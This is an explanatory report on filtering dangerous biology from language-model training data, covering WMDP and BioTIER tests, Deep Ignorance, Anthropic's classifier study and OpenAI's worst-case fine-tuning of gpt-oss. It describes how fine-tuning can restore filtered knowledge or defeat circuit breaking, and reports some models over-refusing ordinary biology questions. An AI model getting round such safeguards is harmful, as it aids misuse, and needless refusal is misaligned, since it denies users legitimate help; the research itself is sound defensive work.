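Current models score so high on WMDP that the test no longer separates them clearly. GPT-4 had already scored 82.2 per cent on the biology questions when Li and colleagues published the test in 2024. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four open models scored between 78.1 and 86.4 per cent, and the best two were 0.1 percentage points apart. A developer could not use a difference that small to decide which model would be more useful to an attacker.

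A high score on WMDP doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that a model might know every fact and still be unable to combine them into a plan. They consider a low score more informative, because a model that lacks the basic knowledge probably can't help much. WMDP is therefore still useful for checking whether exclusion or unlearning has worked, although a model can raise its score through shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to compare unlearning methods on two small models.

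Newer tests cover knowledge that is harder to find. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 text-only questions about routine laboratory knowledge and fixing failed experiments. A score of 33 per cent beats the median expert, even though the experts answered only questions in their own areas of expertise. Another test in the report, World-Class Biology, has 96 questions that require written answers, so a model can't gain marks by eliminating choices.

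These tests leave more room to distinguish strong models, but they can't replace a definition of the dangerous content, because they measure general expertise in biology, most of which is useful to legitimate scientists. Specialists also missed most of the questions in their own areas, so a developer shouldn't rely on one or two of them to map a whole field.

### BioTIER's three tiers

WMDP has one category of knowledge to remove. *BioTIER*, a newer test published in July 2026, divides biology into three tiers, so that its experts can treat knowledge as risky without recommending that every model lack it. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, developed the tiers with specialists from several other institutions, including RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

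BioTIER consists of 542 prompts, which are requests that a user might send to a model. It measures whether the model answers or refuses them. Each tier contains a number of themes, and each comes with a recommendation:

| Tier | What it covers | Prompts | Themes | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow set of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | 17 | Exclude from pretraining data, and refuse almost everyone |
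| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research with scientific uses and notable potential for misuse | 149 | 12 | Allow for verified scientists whose institutions oversee them |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and general questions about risky subjects | 144 | 24 | Answer freely |

The top tier's only exception is for researchers who need to check that the exclusion worked. The bottom tier matters as much for a definition as the other two, because it includes material that an overcautious filter would wrongly remove. Ten of its 24 themes lie close to the boundary, with questions about how viruses reproduce, how epidemics spread or how countries negotiated the ban on biological weapons.

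Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote all the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review, and the reviewers included it only if they reached a consensus. The team then used language models to rate the prompts for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill they implied, and to look for gaps in coverage. The experts wrote more prompts to fill these and put them through the same review. They also varied the tone and wording, and left organisms unnamed in some prompts, so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

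Requiring consensus is a reasonable way to build a test, because a model shouldn't lose marks on questions that experts can't agree about. It's less helpful for building a filter, because the team could leave out contested prompts, but a filter has to keep or remove every document, including those the reviewers would have disagreed about. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds involve subjective judgement and that doubtful cases may remain. They don't report how often the reviewers initially disagreed, which would have indicated how common doubtful cases are.

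The prompts also show a weakness in definitions based on lists of organisms. Marshall and colleagues labelled the prompts that concern pathogens or toxins on US and international control lists. Only 82 of the 249 top-tier prompts (33 per cent) have this label, compared with 92 of the 149 middle-tier prompts (62 per cent). Excluding text that mentions a listed organism would therefore affect much of the research that Marshall and colleagues want scientists to have, and miss most of the subjects they consider catastrophic. In the worst cases, the methods and intended uses seem to matter more than which organism or toxin is involved.

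Marshall and colleagues then tested 52 models from ten developers. On the 398 prompts in the two upper tiers, the models' refusal rates ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 per cent, and all 52 models consistently refused only 10 of the prompts. Some of this variation is due to developers that made little effort to prevent misuse in biology, but those that did try also set different limits on what their models would answer. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. The most cautious model answered only 76.3 per cent of the prompts in the bottom tier, and its unnecessary refusals were concentrated near the boundary.

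Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one theme of the top tier, and that theme accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Because so many companies share this gap, it looks more like a subject missing from their definitions than separate technical failures. Companies that consult the same few specialists, or copy one another's categories, could easily miss the same subjects.

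### Where expert judgement goes wrong

Experts can disagree because they imagine different attackers or because they accept different levels of risk. Discussion may resolve the first kind of disagreement, especially if everyone is given the same threat model, but it may not resolve the second. A developer should therefore have experts label the same documents separately before they discuss them, and record how often they agree.

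The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when dangerous documents are rare. Suppose two experts each mark 10 per cent of a sample as dangerous, and agree on 90 per cent of the documents. If both had chosen at random, they would still have agreed on 82 per cent, because most documents would have received two harmless labels. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance (90 − 82) by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (100 − 82). The result is 0.44, which means the experts have a fairly weak shared understanding of what counts as dangerous.

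Developers can use the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, to gather expert judgments about which content is dangerous. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for junior people to contradict senior ones. If the experts still disagree after several rounds, the question is one of values, and the developer should decide it openly instead of hiding the disagreement in an average.

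Experts may also misjudge the importance of their own field. People who study biological weapons spend their careers thinking about misuse, so they may see danger in material that thousands of others use harmlessly. Researchers who depend on that material have reason to emphasise its benefits, as Osterholm suspected in the H5N1 dispute. Neither Li and colleagues nor Marshall and colleagues measured this bias.

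Using reviewers from different organisations, as Li and colleagues did, helps only if those organisations have different interests. A developer should include people who would lose something if the text were removed, such as vaccine researchers, doctors and teachers. BioTIER's bottom tier provides another safeguard, because experts who have to write down what a model should answer can't ignore the drawbacks of caution.

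Experts may also fail to mention their tacit knowledge, the know-how they use without thinking. They can misjudge what beginners find hard, as they did about growing cells in the 2025 laboratory trial. Some WMDP questions cover practical knowledge, such as fixing failed experiments, but experts can only write questions about difficulties they remember having.

Watching people work can reveal more than asking them. Rodriguez and colleagues needed the notebooks from that trial to discover how many failures in DNA assembly came from choices that written information could have improved. A developer that relied on the first impression might have assumed that the task depended on hands-on practice and left the relevant text in its training data.

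Finally, the consultation can itself produce dangerous information, because an expert who explains exactly which papers matter, and why, has done part of an attacker's research. This is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, and it exists even if every paper is public. Published projects have dealt with it by limiting what they release. Li and colleagues kept their 122 sensitive questions private. Marshall and colleagues concealed which theme most models answered, and offer their data on request to organisations with a record in AI safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not the documents their filters removed.

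This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes in the definition. Using a public test of proxy knowledge, like WMDP, is a compromise, because other researchers can examine the test but it covers the dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Developers can also reduce the risk during the consultation by asking experts to judge existing documents instead of suggesting new ones, and by not giving any one person the complete list.

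### From questions to documents

WMDP and BioTIER don't sort documents directly, because each question covers one piece of knowledge, while a paper contains many, most of which may be harmless. Somebody therefore has to write a separate rule for text. Li and colleagues wrote one when they collected material on computer attacks for their unlearning experiments. A passage counted only if it gave enough technical detail and clear enough instructions for someone to carry out an attack, which excluded textbooks that discussed the subject without such detail. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 10 under this rule, and they used only passages that scored at least 9.

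O'Brien and colleagues took performance on WMDP's biology questions as their target instead of writing a new definition, though they acknowledge that real use would require careful boundaries. This was sensible for an experiment on whether exclusion works, because it let them compare their results with earlier work on unlearning and avoid creating a new sensitive list.

The filter O'Brien and colleagues built was several steps away from the original experts. Li and colleagues had collected the scientific papers behind the WMDP biology questions for use in unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in that collection, then searched their training data for those terms. They also trained a classifier on examples that included documents labelled by experts. What counted as dangerous could shift at every step. An expert might have used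 a paper for one worrying detail, but the key terms could come from any part of it and also appear in thousands of harmless papers.

A company that copied this approach for a product would also adopt choices that Li and colleagues made in 2024 for a public test. They focused on agents that could cause pandemics, left out the most sensitive questions, and included much that an unskilled person could already find online. These choices suit a threat model about people with basic training better than one about a well-resourced team seeking a new kind of weapon. If the company were worried about such a team, its experts would need to start again by working out what the team lacks, and a low WMDP score would not show whether they had succeeded.

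## Comparing models trained with and without the content

To find out whether training on contested text makes a model more dangerous, a developer has to compare models that differ only in whether they trained on it. Experts can judge that a document looks dangerous, but their judgement doesn't establish that training on it has this effect.

Researchers have published two designs for this comparison. In paired pretraining, they train two models from scratch in the same way, except that only one model's data includes the contested text. In a fine-tuning comparison, they train an existing model further on that text and measure what it gains.

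### What each design can measure

Paired pretraining compares the two options the developer is choosing between, which are training with the text and training without it. Retraining a model for every document is too expensive, but retraining it once without a whole category of text is feasible. If everything else is equal and the model trained without the text does worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, the missing text explains the difference.

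Comparing the same two models can also show the side effects of exclusion, if researchers test them on neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of their corpus. They then measured each model's error in predicting the correct answers to test questions. For their largest model, with about one billion parameters, filtering raised this error by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general ones. The increase for biology was about a third of that for medicine, and they would have missed it if they had tested only medicine and general knowledge.

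Removing text leaves a smaller corpus, and a model trained on fewer tokens will probably be worse at everything. To keep the comparison fair, O'Brien and colleagues gave all their models the same number of tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents twice. Anthropic avoided this repetition in its paired experiment by drawing the filtered data from a larger pool.

A filter that removes much of the science from the annealing data may also lower a model's score on a biology test because the model has seen less science of any kind. For one of their models, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with other scientific documents that their classifier had approved.

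The unfiltered model must also do well enough on tests of the subject for filtering to cause a measurable drop. Rathi and Radford found in early experiments that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to a more educational corpus. They studied medicine instead of a dangerous subject because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to reveal dangerous capabilities.

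Cost is the main drawback of paired pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining runs through a computing contract worth $476,000, and each run took about five days on 128 specialised chips. A company is unlikely to train a leading model twice, so it would have to compare smaller models and assume the result carries over, although Rathi and Radford found that the effect of filtering changes with model size.

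A fine-tuning comparison takes much less compute because the model already exists. *MiST* (2026), a study of cybersecurity training, includes a comparison of this general kind. The researchers gave one copy of an existing eight-billion-parameter model additional training on cybersecurity text, then put that copy and an unmodified one through identical post-training. The average cybersecurity score was 57.6 without the additional text and 62.4 with it, and the largest gains were on applied analysis tasks. If the post-training had differed, the gain could have come from that difference instead of the cybersecurity text.

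This design measures what the text adds to a particular model, which may be quite different from what the model would lack if the developer had excluded it from the start. An existing model has probably already trained on much of the contested text, or on other documents with the same information. A small gain could mean that the text is harmless, or that the model had already learned the information.

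A large gain can also mislead. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a model's refusals or make it more familiar with the format of a test. Researchers can check for this by fine-tuning a second copy on a similar amount of unrelated text:

effect of the contested text = score after training on it − score after training on unrelated text

If both copies improve equally, the contested text has taught the model nothing that the test can detect.

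Researchers can also combine the designs by fine-tuning a filtered model on the kind of text it missed. This is how they measure tamper resistance. If U is the unfiltered model's score, F is the filtered model's score and F′ is the filtered model's score after fine-tuning, then:

share of the lost ability regained = (F′ − F) / (U − F)

A filter is more tamper-resistant if it takes more training to bring this share close to 1. The comparison needs the unfiltered model because the ability the filter removed cannot be measured without U.

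### How O'Brien and colleagues set up Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues released *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2026. They wanted to know whether removing documents related to biological threats from a model's training data would leave it without proxy knowledge of those threats, whether it would still do well at other things, and how hard it would be to teach it the missing knowledge later.

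They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of English web text in pretraining and another 50 billion tokens in annealing. Half the annealing data was more web text, and most of the rest was academic writing, encyclopedia articles and worked examples of following instructions.

The researchers' full filter first flagged any document that contained at least two of the 6,178 key terms from the WMDP papers, and the classifier then checked only the flagged documents. Searching for words takes little computation, and more than 90 per cent of documents never reached the classifier. Even when the researchers used both steps throughout, filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

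They concentrated on two filtered models. For both, they filtered the pretraining data with the word list alone, removing every flagged document, or 8.42 per cent of the total. The models differed in how the annealing data was filtered. For the "strong filter" model, they again removed every flagged document, which came to 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents. For the "weak filter" model, they kept flagged documents that the classifier labelled harmless, so they removed only 4.96 per cent.

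That word list removed a great deal of harmless text. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining corpus's roughly 410 million documents, or about 34.5 million, whereas the expert collection from which its terms came had only 24,453. On a set of labelled documents, the list caught 98 per cent of the target material, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was target material. More than a third of the documents in that set were targets, far more than in ordinary web text, so the list's precision in the real corpus was probably much lower. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, so their experiment measures the effect of removing a broad range of technical biology. A narrower filter might have had less effect.

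They also designed the training so that the unfiltered model would know enough to make the comparison informative. They put more science into the annealing data than a similar published mix contained, and chose the amount of training so that the unfiltered model would reach 50 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. They spent the rest of their budget on more filtering experiments, so their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4 per cent.

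### How multiple-choice tests can mislead

Random guessing should score about 25 per cent on WMDP, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the biology questions. A model that had learned to do this could score well above chance without having learned any biology, so a filter that worked perfectly might appear to have failed.

To see how common such shortcuts were, they gave three other language models the four possible answers to each question without the question itself. The models still scored between 50 and 55 per cent. Memorising the published test probably doesn't explain this, since one of the three had a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP came out.

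All three models correctly answered the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the test, without seeing them. If they had been guessing independently, they would all have been right on about 20 questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, leaving a stricter test of 868.

They also created a cloze test, in which the model can't compare the answers. They gave the model only the question and measured the probability it assigned to each of the four answers separately, adjusting for length. The most probable answer counted as the model's choice. This makes tricks such as picking the odd one out much harder. They left out 197 questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer, and kept 1,076. The change of format makes a large difference even for stronger models. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 72.4 per cent on the whole test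 to 46.3 per cent on the cloze version.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed multiple-choice biology questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their word list flagged. Both models gained about two percentage points on the stricter test and the gap between them hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the difference.

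Even the researchers' stricter tests may measure something other than knowledge. In one experiment, they had a language model rewrite the biology papers to contain false information, then added the results to the annealing data of a filtered model. They expected this to make the model even more ignorant, but its scores on the proxy tests often rose. False statements shouldn't teach a model true facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents familiarised it with the language of biology and made it better at guessing.

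Finally, a test may cover knowledge that the removed documents never contained. *SHRED* (2026), a study of unlearning, compares the correct WMDP answers with the collections of text that Li and colleagues supplied for removing that knowledge. Only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity answers shared at least one substantial word with the cybersecurity collection. For biology, 92.9 per cent did, but many of the matches were coincidences. If a model still passes the test after a developer removes a collection, it may have learned the answers from other documents, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the filter missed anything it should have caught.

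### What the filtered models still knew

Filtering reduced proxy knowledge on every version of the biology test, with little change in general ability:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 questions that models could guess | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The 868 remaining questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
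| Cloze version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the cloze version, the strong-filter model did no better than chance. On the 868 stricter questions, both filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but still better than chance. The filtered models may have kept some of the knowledge, or the questions may contain shortcuts that the researchers didn't find.

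The strong filter lowered the score on the 405 guessable questions by 24 percentage points, compared with 8.5 points on the others. Filtering should hardly have affected the guessable questions if answering them required no knowledge of biology, so knowing some biology presumably helps a model recognise which answer sounds plausible. Including these questions in the test therefore raises every model's score and also makes the filter look more effective.

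With 868 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 percentage points, so the small differences in the table can't establish which filter worked better. The drop of more than eight points from the unfiltered model is too large for the choice of questions to explain.

Luck in training is harder to rule out. The four general tests cover academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning, predicting how a situation continues, and predicting the last word of a passage. Most of the weak-filter model's apparent improvement came from the last test, where it scored 54.1 per cent and the other two models about 47 per cent. Removing biology documents seems unlikely to have made a model better at this task. Training several models with each filter, from different random starting points, would show how much scores vary by chance, but it would also multiply the cost of training. Glarou and Jaggi,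 whose models were much smaller, also trained only one model of each kind.

O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering caused no observable loss of unrelated abilities. That conclusion is reasonable for the subjects they tested, but standard tests could easily miss a loss in a specialised field. Their tests of harmless biology left out virology, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the filtered model would be for a vaccine laboratory's work. They acknowledge that removing so much text might affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

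They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when the model encounters an unwanted subject. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the cloze version. If nobody could change the weights, these results would give a developer little reason to prefer filtering, especially since circuit breaking doesn't require training a new model.

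### Training the missing knowledge back in

The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models, first on unrelated encyclopedia text. The circuit-breaking models quickly regained their proxy knowledge even though the new text didn't contain it, so circuit breaking must have hidden the knowledge without removing it. The filtered models' scores didn't change, as one would expect if they had never learned the material.

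O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the collection of biology papers behind WMDP, a demanding test because the collection includes papers that the question writers had used. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps (updates to the model's weights). The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards withstood. The longest attempt in the earlier studies they reviewed had lasted 3,000 steps.

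They doubt that this is enough. Their test ended at 10,000 steps, which they point out is not much training in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost, so the main obstacle is finding suitable text. They also describe their attacks as a lower bound on what is possible, since someone else might find a more effective one.

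Some public descriptions of the result have been less cautious. Casper said in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment supports the weaker claim that filtered models acquired proxy knowledge much more slowly than models with other safeguards. The researchers also released an unfiltered model for comparison, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, and in its documentation they invite others to look for situations in which filtering is less tamper-resistant than they found.

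Later work suggests that the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore filtered knowledge depends heavily on how researchers measure recovery. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until they predicted unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For their largest model, this took about 100,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Maiwald and colleagues also restored almost all the lost performance of filtered protein models by fine-tuning them on the removed data.

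These findings don't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model can become better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning the facts it would need to answer difficult questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller, and their unfiltered versions probably knew less medicine, so the filtered models had less to catch up on. The question-based measure is more relevant to a developer worried about an attacker who needs correct answers. But the two results differ so much that a developer who reports how many tokens it takes to defeat a filter should also explain what the model could do afterwards.

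### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering offered almost no protection when the researchers gave the model the missing information. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology papers and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The models answered them once without the abstracts and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

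Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. The filtered models could use facts they hadn't learned in training because they had learned to read scientific English from the rest of the corpus. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this by interfering with their handling of the subject, even when the abstract contained the answer. However, no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

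O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can search for the right document could read it without the model. This argument, like the availability argument in general, is more convincing for a simple fact than for a paper the person can find but not understand.

The test is also easier than real research because the researchers had already chosen the correct abstract. An attacker's model would have to find it, recognise that it was relevant and perhaps combine it with several others. The experiment didn't measure whether filtering makes this harder, so it shows that filtered models can use dangerous information they are given, but not how often they would find it themselves.

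### From test scores to practical help

A multiple-choice score measures whether a model can recognise a correct statement among three incorrect ones. Someone trying to produce a weapon would need the model to suggest an approach without being given options, adapt it to the available equipment, and work out what went wrong when the approach failed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, doesn't measure biological risk directly, since that risk may also depend on interpreting images and using software tools.

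Rathi and Radford's results illustrate how much the question format can matter. They filtered medical text from training data by excluding either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases within them. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. The models then wrote answers to common health questions, which another language model graded. Removing words and phrases made these answers about ten times less correct, but removing whole documents did much less damage. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the health questions were easier and a model graded the answers. Still, a developer that looked only at the exam scores would have thought that both methods had removed nearly all of the models' medical knowledge.

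A high score can be just as misleading about how much a model would help someone in practice. The far more capable models in the 2025 laboratory trial didn't measurably help novices complete the core tasks, and the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, which answers barely half the WMDP questions, would probably have helped them even less. *Deep Ignorance* therefore shows that exclusion can keep a model from learning a certain kind of knowledge, but its unfiltered model posed little real danger in the first place.

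The direct way to measure the practical effect would be to give novices either a filtered model or its unfiltered counterpart and compare what they could do. This would require many participants and two versions of a model capable enough to be useful. A cheaper compromise would be to have both models answer open-ended questions about fixing failed experiments, and ask specialists to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

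### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer about to publish a model's weights may care more about how dangerous others could make the model than about what exclusion achieved. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated what a skilled, well-funded attacker might achieve with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Before its release, they fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

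The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says OpenAI ran the study to learn whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, its threshold for serious risk, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared their fine-tuned versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below that threshold, and with the leading open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

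The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3 overall. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but wouldn't significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. It applies to the models of August 2025, so a developer releasing a stronger model now would have to repeat the study.

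This design can inform a decision about release, but it provides little evidence about whether to exclude particular text, because there was no otherwise identical version of gpt-oss with the text left in. Wallace and colleagues made one rough comparison, with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and approximately halved several of its biology datasets, but hadn't made the same reduction for o4-mini. The researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but the two models performed about equally well.

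That result doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two OpenAI models weren't a matched pair and may have differed in many other ways. Halving a dataset is also very different from removing nearly every document on a subject. If ten documents report the same fact, a model trained on five of them can probably still learn it. To keep a model from learning particular facts, a developer therefore has to find and remove almost all the documents that contain them, and reducing the total amount of biology in the corpus is a poor substitute.

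## Turning the decision into a filter

To find those documents, the developer needs a program that applies the experts' definition to the whole corpus. The program gives each document a score, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold.

### From a written definition to a score

Developers usually have people or a capable language model label a sample according to the written definition, then train a smaller model to label the rest of the corpus the same way. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this for harmful web text. They wrote a scoring guide from 0 for safe text to 5 for the most harmful, and had an OpenAI model score a sample and give a short reason for each score. They then scored the full corpus with two models that needed less compute: a seven-billion-parameter model that followed the same guide, and a much smaller classifier trained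 on 10,000 labelled examples. They kept the higher of the two scores for each document because they would rather remove some harmless text than miss harmful text.

Two developers can share a definition and a classifier and still exclude very different amounts of text if they choose different score thresholds. Maini and colleagues trained one model only on documents that scored 0. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran that team's classifier on about 500 million documents but counted a document as harmful only if it scored 3 or more, which covered 5.5 per cent of the text.

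Lowering the threshold raises recall, usually at the expense of precision. Researchers often combine the two in a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. It gives them equal weight, which may not suit a developer that considers missing a dangerous document much worse than removing a harmless one.

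A high F1 score can also be misleading, because test sets usually contain a far larger share of dangerous documents than the web does. Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it flags 950 dangerous documents and 10 harmless ones, so its precision is 99 per cent and its F1 score is 0.97. In a corpus of a million documents that includes the same 1,000 dangerous ones, it flags the same 950 dangerous documents but 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 9 per cent.

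Filters for ordinary web text make both kinds of error. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters, human annotators marked 76 sentences as practical how-to information that they would keep. One annotator pointed out that removing such a sentence would take health information away from people with the condition it described. The annotators marked another 35 as invitations to substance abuse, including an advertisement for cannabis sweets that the filters had not flagged.

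### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Anthropic's paired experiment began with a comparison of ways to score documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove harmful information about CBRN weapons, and tried methods that differed enormously in cost:

| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Counts how densely names from a harmful list occur | Lowest |
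| Word statistics | Learns which words and pairs of words mark harmful text | Very low |
| Fine-tuned small model | Learns from labelled harmful and harmless examples | Moderate |
| Prompted large model | Compares the document with written rules | High |
| Held-out loss | Checks whether a model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |

The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing these methods, so they generated some. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, answer harmless exam questions in chemistry and biology, and had a version of it without the usual refusals answer questions from WMDP. A good classifier should separate the two sets of answers.

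Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. The fine-tuned small model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on every document in a pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model for the whole corpus and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

The second step made the filter worse. Models trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones the large model had scored well on. They also suspect that the line between harmful and harmless content is too subtle to describe fully in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. Adding the list of names to the small model didn't consistently help either, perhaps because the small model already caught most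 of the documents that contained them. The researchers therefore used the small model alone.

Rathi and Radford set several classifiers to remove a fifth of the tokens each, and found that those with higher scores suppressed the unwanted subject more for the same damage elsewhere. But they had scored the classifiers on text from the corpus they were going to filter. Together, the two results suggest that a developer should have experts label a sample of its real training data and give little weight to small differences in scores on synthetic examples.

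Chen and colleagues also read a sample of the flagged documents and found that the contents matched the information they wanted to remove. This is a useful check on precision, but it can't show what the filter missed. To estimate recall, somebody has to look for dangerous documents among those the filter kept, which is slow when they are rare.

### What a reduction of a third means

Having chosen a filter, the researchers trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP's four-choice questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They described this as a 33 per cent reduction relative to chance, because a model that guesses should get 25 per cent:

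- Margin over chance without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
- Margin over chance with filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points
- Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33 per cent

A third sounds much larger than 2.9 points because the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered model knew about 8. The filter therefore removed about a third of what the model knew, but this was only about 4 questions in every 100.

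The relative figure is better for comparing filters across models with different baseline knowledge. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions by 12.9 points, more than four times the drop in Anthropic's experiment. But the unfiltered model also scored much further above chance, and that margin fell by 46 per cent, much closer to the one-third reduction in Anthropic's experiment. Even this comparison is rough, because the tests covered different subjects.

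The drop in points better shows how differently the two models would perform for a user, and here they would hardly differ. It also makes the uncertainty easier to judge. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the relative reduction has a standard error of 5 to 6 percentage points. With a weaker starting model, the same errors would make the relative figure almost meaningless, because a change of a fraction of a point could look like a large reduction.

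Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or harmless chemistry and biology at the filter threshold they selected, although the mathematics results varied a good deal between thresholds. They chose that threshold after testing several, so the trade-off may look slightly better than it would in a new experiment. They also didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the missing knowledge.

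The experiment is good evidence that a classifier that needs little compute can remove some dangerous knowledge from a model without obvious side effects. It is weak evidence about how much knowledge the same filter would remove from a leading model, which could answer far more than 12 questions in 100 without guessing and might have learned many of those answers from several documents.

### Removing words instead of documents

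Anthropic's filter had to keep or discard each document whole. Rathi and Radford tested whether a finer filter could remove more of the unwanted subject and less of everything else. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the unwanted subject.

Their corpus shows why whole documents are a crude unit for filtering. About 77 per cent of the documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier marked only 18 per cent as medical, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing the marked documents discarded a lot of harmless text and left in the medical passages scattered through the rest.

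To filter individual tokens, Rathi and Radford needed a label for each one, and there were too many to label by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They selected about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, so that it would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.

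They used these labels to train a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may be a medical or a computing term. The classifier's F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for one built on a larger general-purpose model, and it required little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the result. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the training software never adjusts the weights to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token in the input. They compared token and document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters at a range of thresholds, removing between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same drop in performance on medicine, filtering tokens consistently reduced performance on biology less than filtering documents did.

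They expressed the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

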